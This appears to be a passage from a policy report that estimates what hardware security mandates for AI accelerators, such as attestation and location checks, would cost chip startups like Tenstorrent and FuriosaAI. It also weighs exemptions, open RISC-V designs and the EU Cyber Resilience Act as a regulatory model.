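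| Chips sold | Cost per chip | Share of a $40,000 price | Share of a $20,000 price | Share of a $5,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $20 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 60,000 | $333 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | 5% | 10% | 40% |

If the startup's $20,000 chip costs $8,000 to manufacture, the extra $2,000 takes a sixth of its gross profit. The startup could not easily pass this on to customers, because NVIDIA's cost would rise by only $20 a chip. Its investors would probably bear most of the loss.

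Investors also have to wait for their money. If the startup spends the $20 million two years before its average sale, and its backers expect a return of 25% a year, it has to recover about $31 million, or $3,100 per unit. A large vendor that can raise money at 10% a year has to recover about $24 million, or $24 per unit.

At Level 3, the engineering cost guessed above, $45 million to $120 million, would come to $4,500 to $12,000 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips. The upper figure equals the startup's gross profit. A large vendor could also reuse much of the work in its next design, while a startup may not survive long enough to design another chip.

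### Startups that were still independent in late 2026

Tenstorrent (2026) announced on 19 October that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion. The company has offices in six cities, from Santa Clara to Bangalore, and sells RISC-V-based accelerators as single cards, workstations and large servers. About five months earlier, Intel and Qualcomm had shown interest in buying it for up to $5 billion, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at a $6.2B valuation*.

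Even $1.5 billion would not cover several years of operation at Tenstorrent, its chief executive, Jim Keller, told Bloomberg, because component prices had risen and suppliers wanted payment sooner. In the same interview, summarised in Financiarul's *Jim Keller explică de ce finanțarea Tenstorrent nu acoperă mai mulți ani*, he described unit sales of $50 million. The illustrative $20 million would be 40% of that.

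Tenstorrent also licenses its processor designs to companies that make their own chips, including Samsung and LG. Under a universal mandate, each customer would have to connect and test a root of trust in its own chip, so the industry would pay for that work several times. Tenstorrent publishes the firmware for its Blackhole accelerator cards as open source, so outsiders can inspect the code, but a regulator would still need attestation to know which version a card is running.

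FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, raised $620 million in October 2026 at a valuation of about $2.9 billion. Its current accelerator, RNGD, went into mass production in January, and the company aims to make 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. It has not fully disclosed its deliveries or revenue, according to Báo Mới's *FuriosaAI huy động 620 triệu USD, mở rộng sản xuất chip AI*. If it sold 60,000 cards, the $20 million would come to $333 per card.

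FuriosaAI has already paid some of that cost. Its specification for RNGD lists secure boot with a root of trust, and *Introducing Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* lists a TPM and attestation for the controller that manages the server. A Level 2 rule would also require the card itself to sign reports, and FuriosaAI would need to run or rent a verifier for them.

SiMa.ai makes low-power chips for robots, drones and cars. It raised $150 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, and its next hardware is due in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*). The Chip Security Act would not cover these chips because they are not for data centres, but a universal mandate would. On the 30-month schedule used above, a chip due in mid-2028 would be a year into its design by January 2027. A Level 2 rule that took effect then would delay it by about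 four months.

SambaNova, which makes chips for running trained AI models, raised $1 billion in July at a valuation of $11 billion (Deutscher 2026: *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*). The table compares the illustrative $20 million with each company's latest funding round.

| Company | Latest round | Valuation | $20 million as a share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
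| Tenstorrent | $1.5 billion | $6.2 billion | 1.3% |
| SambaNova | $1 billion | $11 billion | 2% |
| FuriosaAI | $620 million | $2.9 billion | 3.2% |
| SiMa.ai | $150 million | $1.45 billion | 13% |

These companies are unusually well funded, so the burden would be lighter for them than for a typical startup. A younger firm with $50 million would have to spend 40% of it to comply.

### What studies of firm size have measured

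The broadest evidence comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), which estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance. It rates 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combines the ratings with US government survey data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share is 1.34% on the most conservative measure.

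The share is highest at mid-sized firms. At around 500 employees, it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues find that this is likely because many rules exempt small firms, and large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. They find no evidence that differences in enforcement explain the pattern.

The result only partly applies to chip design. The smallest firms pay less partly because of exemptions, and a mandate without exemptions would remove that advantage. The study measures wages and, in an extended version, equipment. It leaves out forgone profits, payments to outside advisers and the cost of setting up a compliance system, which are large items for a chip vendor. The pattern is also weaker in manufacturing.

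The cost of complying with much ordinary regulation grows with a firm, since more employees mean more payroll and safety records. But the cost of adding a root of trust to a chip design hardly changes with sales, so the gap in burden between large and small vendors could be far wider than 47%.

Outside audits are a closer comparison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires many public companies to have an auditor check their financial controls. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared audit fees with revenue. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows that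 fees fell as a share of revenue with each step up in company size.

That ninefold gap mainly shows that any outside audit has a large fixed cost. It doesn't measure the cost of the new check, because regulators had not yet applied it to most of the smallest companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined the cost of the check itself at 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and generally levelled off the next year. The sample was too small to represent all public companies.

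The Pentagon has estimated a similar cost for cybersecurity. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. According to the department's cost table, as reproduced by the compliance company Lazarus Alliance, contractors that need an outside assessment at the programme's middle level would spend $104,670 every three years if they are small and $117,768 if they are larger. Spread over the three years, that is about 0.7% of revenue for a small contractor earning $5 million a year and about 0.008% for a larger one earning $500 million.

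### Costs that buyers already impose

The Pentagon's estimate leaves out the cost of the security measures themselves, because earlier rules already required them. The department said contractors should "already have" incurred those costs, according to DefenseScoop. The same reasoning could apply to accelerators, since large cloud companies demand much of Level 2 from their suppliers.

The CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra is meant to define the functions that "must be implemented" in the chip of any device in a cloud platform. A design from the Open Compute Project requires server components to hold a root-of-trust key, check the signature on their firmware and let the vendor revoke old versions. These industry documents have no legal force, but a startup that ignored them would struggle to sell to the companies behind them.

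If a startup had already spent the $12 million on a root of trust to win cloud customers, a mandate would add only $8 million of the illustrative $20 million. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $800 each instead of $2,000. The startup would not get a similar saving on Level 3, because cloud companies have no reason to ask for chips that outsiders can throttle.

The burden also depends on who a startup's customers are. Keller said that the companies Tenstorrent supplies do not sell to the largest cloud operators, according to Financiarul. Makers of robots and cars have their own security needs, which may not include signed reports to a remote server, so more of the Level 2 cost could be new for vendors in those markets.

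### Exempting small vendors or weaker chips

A volume threshold would remove the whole cost for vendors below it. The resulting gap in coverage would depend on how much computing power those vendors sell. An RNGD card can do up to 512 trillion low-precision calculations per second, against roughly 2,000 trillion for an H100. By that crude measure, a year's output of 20,000 RNGD cards equals about 5,000 H100s. One exempt vendor of this size would matter little next to the 140,000 chips that the Action Fund estimates were smuggled in 2024, but ten would add the equivalent of 50,000 H100s a year. Buyers who wanted to avoid the mechanism would also seek out exempt vendors.

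A growing vendor could cross the threshold while still selling the same chip, a problem that accounting rules do not have. If the threshold were 30,000 chips a year, a vendor following FuriosaAI's production plan would do so between 2026 and 2027. Because that chip would already be in production, the rule would have to apply only to the vendor's next design, which would extend the gap in coverage by one chip generation.

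US securities law has exemptions that suit startups better. Since 2020 it has exempted some companies with low revenue from the auditor's check, even when investors value them highly. The change was meant for firms such as biotechnology companies that spend years on a product before selling it, and a chip startup worth billions with $50 million in sales is in much the same position. Another exemption covers newly public companies for at most five years.

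Some evidence suggests that exempt companies have weaker controls. GAO examined 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 73% reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. The sample contains only companies that had already made errors, so it does not show how often controls fail at exempt companies in general.

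A performance threshold would help SiMa.ai more than Tenstorrent or FuriosaAI. It would probably leave a smaller gap in coverage, because low-power chips are a poor substitute for data-centre accelerators when training large models. But the regulator would have to keep revising the threshold as chips improved, and vendors could design chips that fall just below it.

### Giving small vendors more time

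The Pentagon is phasing in its certification programme over three years, partly to limit the cost to small firms, according to *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025). Exempting small firms would have excluded about 74% of the contractors the programme is expected to cover.

Extra time helps a chip startup most if it prevents a late launch, because the delays estimated above cost far more than the engineering. Postponing the engineering also lowers its present cost. At a 25% cost of capital, spending $20 million three years later is equivalent to spending about $10 million now.

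A delay would exempt every chip sold in the meantime. A vendor that shipped 40,000 RNGD-class cards a year would ship 120,000 during a three-year delay, equal to about 31,000 H100s on the same crude measure. Many of those cards would still be running when the rule took effect.

Delays can also become permanent exemptions. Larger US public companies have needed the auditor's check since 2004, but the Securities and Exchange Commission kept postponing it for the smallest ones until Congress exempted them in July 2010.

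### Shared blocks and public money

Caliptra is free, and the CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to use its code unmodified, but its specification excludes integrating the block into a chip's physical design. The $12 million estimate already assumes that the vendor starts with a finished block, so a free one would save only the licence fee.

Sharing the work that comes after the sale would save more. The estimate includes $7.5 million for five years of firmware maintenance and servers. If ten small vendors split that equally, each would pay $750,000, and its total cost would fall from $12 million to about $5.3 million. This is a best case, because each architecture needs some firmware of its own. All the chips would still carry the mechanism. But a flaw in the shared firmware would affect all ten vendors, much as the flaw in Infineon's code library affected products from many companies.

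Governments could also pay directly. South Korea's National Growth Fund contributed $280 million to FuriosaAI's latest round, 14 times the illustrative $20 million cost of compliance. The U.S. House amendment directs Commerce to develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of chip security mechanisms but sets no budget for them. Grants of $20 million to 15 startups would cost $300 million, 25 times what the Congressional Budget Office expects Commerce to spend running the Act through 2031.

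Subsidizing startups would keep every chip under the rule, but it would not free up the engineers they need for their main product or bring their launch forward. If a government funded only domestic companies, foreign startups would bear the full cost and could reasonably call the mandate protectionist.

### Waivers and inspections

The waiver in the June text of the Chip Security Act depends on US competitiveness as a whole, so a struggling startup could not rely on it. A universal mandate could let each vendor apply separately, but a decision made after tape-out would be of little use. Large companies can afford better lawyers, so they might win waivers more often than the startups that need them most.

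The regulator could attach a condition, such as requiring the startup to sell only to customers who accept inspections. Suppose 10,000 chips go to 20 sites and each inspection costs $25,000. Annual inspections over a three-year life would cost $1.5 million, or $150 per chip, compared with $2,000 per chip for the mechanism. If the chips were spread across 300 sites, inspections would cost $22.5 million, slightly more than the $20 million for engineering the mechanism.

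An inspection would reveal little about what the chips had computed, so it could replace a location check but not a Level 3 usage limit.

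## Open RISC-V designs

Tenstorrent builds its accelerators on RISC-V, and a universal mandate could apply to it as easily as to NVIDIA, because both companies sell chips. Applying the mandate to an open design that anyone can copy and change would be much harder, and it could not apply to the RISC-V instruction set itself. Arguments about whether "open hardware" could comply often fail to distinguish between the chips, the open designs and the instruction set.

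### The instruction set, the design and the chip

RISC-V is a specification that lists the instructions a processor must execute, such as adding two numbers or loading a value from memory. Whoever builds the processor designs the circuits. RISC-V International, the association that maintains the specification, makes no chips. It could publish an optional extension for attestation, but designers could ignore it.

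A rule aimed at "RISC-V chips" would also apply to the wrong companies. Petrie mentions that NVIDIA's chips contain RISC-V cores, even though NVIDIA keeps its GPU designs closed. The rule would miss a startup that published a complete accelerator design without RISC-V.

An open chip design is source code in a hardware description language, released under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and manufacture it. A regulator could order a publisher in its own country to include a governance mechanism, but it could not recall the copies people had downloaded. Most open accelerators are still research projects, far less powerful than an H100. Vortex, a RISC-V graphics processor that began at Georgia Tech, is one example.

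A finished chip has a seller, a factory and often an importer, and a regulator can hold any of them responsible. Few people could get around such regulation by commissioning their own chips, because even with a free design, the layout, masks, testing and software for a chip on an advanced process would probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Open security blocks in commercial products

The two best-known open roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, both use RISC-V cores. According to Google's blog post *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026), Chromebooks now on sale contain OpenTitan chips from Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Google planned to install them in its data centres later that year. The non-profit company lowRISC maintains the OpenTitan design. Google, Nuvoton and other partners spent five years developing the first chip.

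The project runs more than 40,000 tests on the design every night, and outside laboratories can test it too. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC examined both engineering samples and production chips, assuming a strong attacker (*Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*).

OpenTitan's timeline lists a second version, Darjeeling, for use inside larger chips. In October 2025 Rivos, a startup that designs RISC-V chips for AI, announced that it had securely installed the first keys in a root of trust based on Darjeeling. This is the closest example so far to an open security block in a RISC-V accelerator.

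The CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*. OpenTitan uses the same licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the design without publishing their changes. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no products. The large companies are still involved, since the CHIPS Alliance listed speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA for an industry summit in October 2026.

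According to CHIPS Alliance slides from 2025, anyone may integrate Caliptra or contribute code, but the four founders (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. A regulator that wanted a location or usage function in the standard block would need three of them to agree, and all four design accelerators that a universal mandate would cover.

A small designer gets the block for free but still has to integrate it, set up the keys and provide a verifier.

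### Why an open design does not expose the keys

Publishing the circuits of a root of trust does not reveal the private keys used for attestation. Each chip can generate its own key after manufacture, so the source code shows only how the chip makes the key. An attacker still has to extract the key from each chip.

Petrie's off-switch stores only a public key, so an attacker who read every circuit would learn to recognise a valid licence but not forge one. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for their guarantee processor.

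Openness could also make a mandate easier to accept abroad. A government that suspected a hidden remote switch, as China did with the H20, could inspect the source code of an open block. It would still have to confirm that the factory had built what the code describes. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. This destroys them, so the cost depends on how many the inspectors check.

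### Deleting the mechanism before manufacture

An engineer could take an open accelerator, delete its root of trust and the start-up logic that waits for the root of trust's approval, and send the rest to a factory. The Apache licence allows this. The maker of a closed chip could do the same with its own design, but an open design makes this possible for companies that could not design an accelerator themselves.

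The risk is small while open accelerators are weak. It would grow if a company or government published a competitive one, and a country that opposed the mandate might have a reason to publish one.

Regulators would therefore have to check chips at the factory or at sale. A factory could not just search its customers' layout files for the approved block, because each vendor turns Caliptra's source code into a different layout. The factory could refuse to make accelerators without a certificate, but only factories in countries that enforced the mandate would do so.

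### One certificate and many versions

Google counts about 26,700 changes to OpenTitan since its public launch in 2019, more than 300 a month. A FIPS 140 certificate covers one version, so most of the versions that anyone can download will never be certified.

Modifying the security block adds to the cost. If ten companies each changed it to suit their chips and paid the estimated $200,000 for certification, they would spend $2 million in total. Using Caliptra's code unmodified, as the CHIPS Alliance intends, would avoid much of this expense.

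A volunteer project might not be able to afford even one certificate. Some of the world's richest companies back OpenTitan and Caliptra, but a university group that made 40 research chips would pay $5,000 per chip for certification. Unless somebody else paid or the rule exempted research chips, the group would probably stop making them.

### Firmware that owners cannot change

OpenTitan and the latest version of Caliptra support ownership transfer, which lets a buyer take control of the firmware. Google presents this as a benefit because owners can set their own update schedule. A regulator would want to restrict these transfers, or at least require the chip's reports to show whose key approved the firmware.

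The Apache licence lets a vendor lock its firmware. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Free Software Foundation released in 2007, is stricter. A company that ships GPLv3 code in a consumer product must give owners whatever they need to install a modified version, including keys. A vendor could not use such code in a gaming card that accepts only the vendor's own firmware. The licence makes an exception for firmware that nobody, including the vendor, can change, but then nobody can fix flaws in that firmware.

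GPLv3's requirement covers only consumer products, so a data-centre accelerator would usually be exempt. The Linux kernel uses version 2, which lacks that requirement. A mandate that covered consumer cards would force some vendors to replace GPLv3 components with other code.

The conflict also depends on the level of the mechanism. At Level 2 the vendor has to lock only the root of trust, because the owner can install altered firmware and the chip's signed report will show the change. At Level 3 the owner must not be able to remove the usage limit, so the vendor has to build it into the circuits or lock the firmware that enforces it.

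### The user-control objection

Some people object to locked hardware on principle, whatever the licence allows. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, did so in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), when the industry was beginning to promote the TPM. He wrote that "most people think their computers should obey them, not obey someone else", and called the plan "treacherous computing" because he expected companies to use it to decide which programs people could run and which documents they could read.

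In *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would "acquire a huge amount of power". He also foresaw that a company could pay a laboratory to certify one version of a free operating system. The source code would stay free, but a user who changed it would have an uncertified version, which would not work with services that required the certificate.

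David Safford of IBM Research replied to critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that the chip did not control which programs ran and that its owner could turn it off. He also argued that it was poorly suited to copy protection because IBM had not designed it to resist an owner with physical access to the machine.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override" in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). It would let the owner make the chip send a false report, so that a website or software company could not use accurate reports against the owner. Stallman later added a note to his essay, accepting that the TPMs in PCs were not dangerous because attempts to use them for copy restrictions had failed.

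These replies do not work for a governance mechanism. A location check that the owner could turn off would be useless against smugglers, and an owner override would let smugglers report any location. Stallman's and Anderson's objection is therefore stronger against a universal mandate than it was against the TPM.

Supporters could reasonably defend a rule limited to data-centre accelerators by arguing that these are industrial equipment, and that governments already restrict who may own some kinds of it. The argument is weaker for a universal rule, which would also cover the single cards and workstations that Tenstorrent sells to individual developers. If a rule allowed only approved versions of the company's open-source firmware, customers could read the code but not run their improvements to it. The company would then lose some of the benefit of publishing the code, a loss that the earlier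 engineering estimates do not include.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) offers a legal model for dividing responsibility between open projects and the companies that use their work. It sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including chips sold on their own. The law took effect on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

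| Role | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor with no control over releases | A student who fixes a bug | None |
| Publisher that makes no money from the project | An engineer who posts a design online | None |
| Steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to an open project meant for commercial use | lowRISC, by its own account | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws |
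| Manufacturer | A startup that sells a chip | Assess risks, fix flaws, report exploited ones within 24 hours and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity |

A project becomes commercial if its publisher charges for the product or sells support at a profit, but not merely because companies donate money or code to it. Non-profit organisations are exempt from the manufacturer's duties as long as they spend any surplus on their non-profit aims. OpenSSF's *Stewards playbook* notes that authorities assess steward status project by project, and an organisation can lose it by ending its support for the project.

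Source code must also be public to count as open source. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) excludes code that a vendor shares only with paying customers. A company that licenses source code to another is responsible for what it supplied, but not for the customer's changes. If the same rule applied to governance mechanisms, Tenstorrent would be responsible for the processor designs it licenses, and Samsung or LG for the chips they build from them.

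Manufacturers must check any open component they use, fix its flaws for as long as they support the product, and send their fixes back to the project. lowRISC welcomes this legally required feedback and expects it to improve its designs. It also says that adding OpenTitan to a chip does not by itself subject the chip to stricter assessment, because a product's category depends on its core function. lowRISC stands to gain if more companies adopt its designs, but the draft guidance also bases classification on core functionality.

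Updates are easier than under FIPS 140 because a security fix that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose does not count as a substantial modification. The manufacturer therefore does not have to repeat the assessment. A similar rule would greatly help a governance mechanism that needed new firmware every three months.

### Help for small firms and the expected cost

The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* says the final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, contains 67 practical examples, with particular attention to small firms. The EU has also funded free tools that identify a product's software components and help prepare compliance documents, according to *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026).

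Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Authorities cannot fine stewards, and they cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Some open-source products can skip an otherwise required outside assessment if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.

When the Commission proposed the law in September 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion in total, or roughly 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. At that rate, a startup that sells 10,000 accelerators at $20,000 each would pay $4 million, a fifth of the $20 million assumed earlier for a Level 2 mandate. The comparison is rough because the Commission's figure averages all kinds of software and hardware. It is also a forecast, and most of the duties have not yet started.

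### The same rules for open accelerators

A universal mandate on this model would let anyone publish an accelerator design without a governance mechanism. The first company to sell a chip based on the design would have to add one, so volunteers would pay nothing. Someone could still copy the design and remove the mechanism, but could not legally sell the result in a participating country.

The law would need to mention hardware designs explicitly. The Cyber Resilience Act defines open source in terms of software, and the draft guidance describes source code as instructions that a computer executes. Hardware description code fits this definition poorly because engineers use it to produce circuits. lowRISC considers itself a steward, but the guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

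Research chips would need an exemption too. The act lets companies show non-compliant prototypes at trade fairs if they label them, and release unfinished software for testing. A mandate could similarly exempt designs produced in quantities of fewer than, say, 100 chips, which would leave almost no gap in coverage.

Chips that a company or government makes for its own use would leave a much larger gap. The act covers commercially supplied products and excludes those developed only for national security. Google installs many of its TPUs in its own data centres, and a state laboratory could manufacture an open design without selling any chips. To cover these chips, a mandate would have to apply when a factory makes an accelerator or an operator switches it on.

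If an open project published an accelerator with a root of trust already connected, every company that built on it could reuse that work, which would reduce the cost of compliance in a way that closed designs cannot. The earlier estimate for integration, keys and firmware was $4.5 million. If half of that went on connecting and verifying the source code, four companies that split that cost equally would each save about $1.7 million, or 14% of the $12 million total. But whichever company did the work first would also be paying for its rivals, so a government that wanted the saving would probably have to fund the work.
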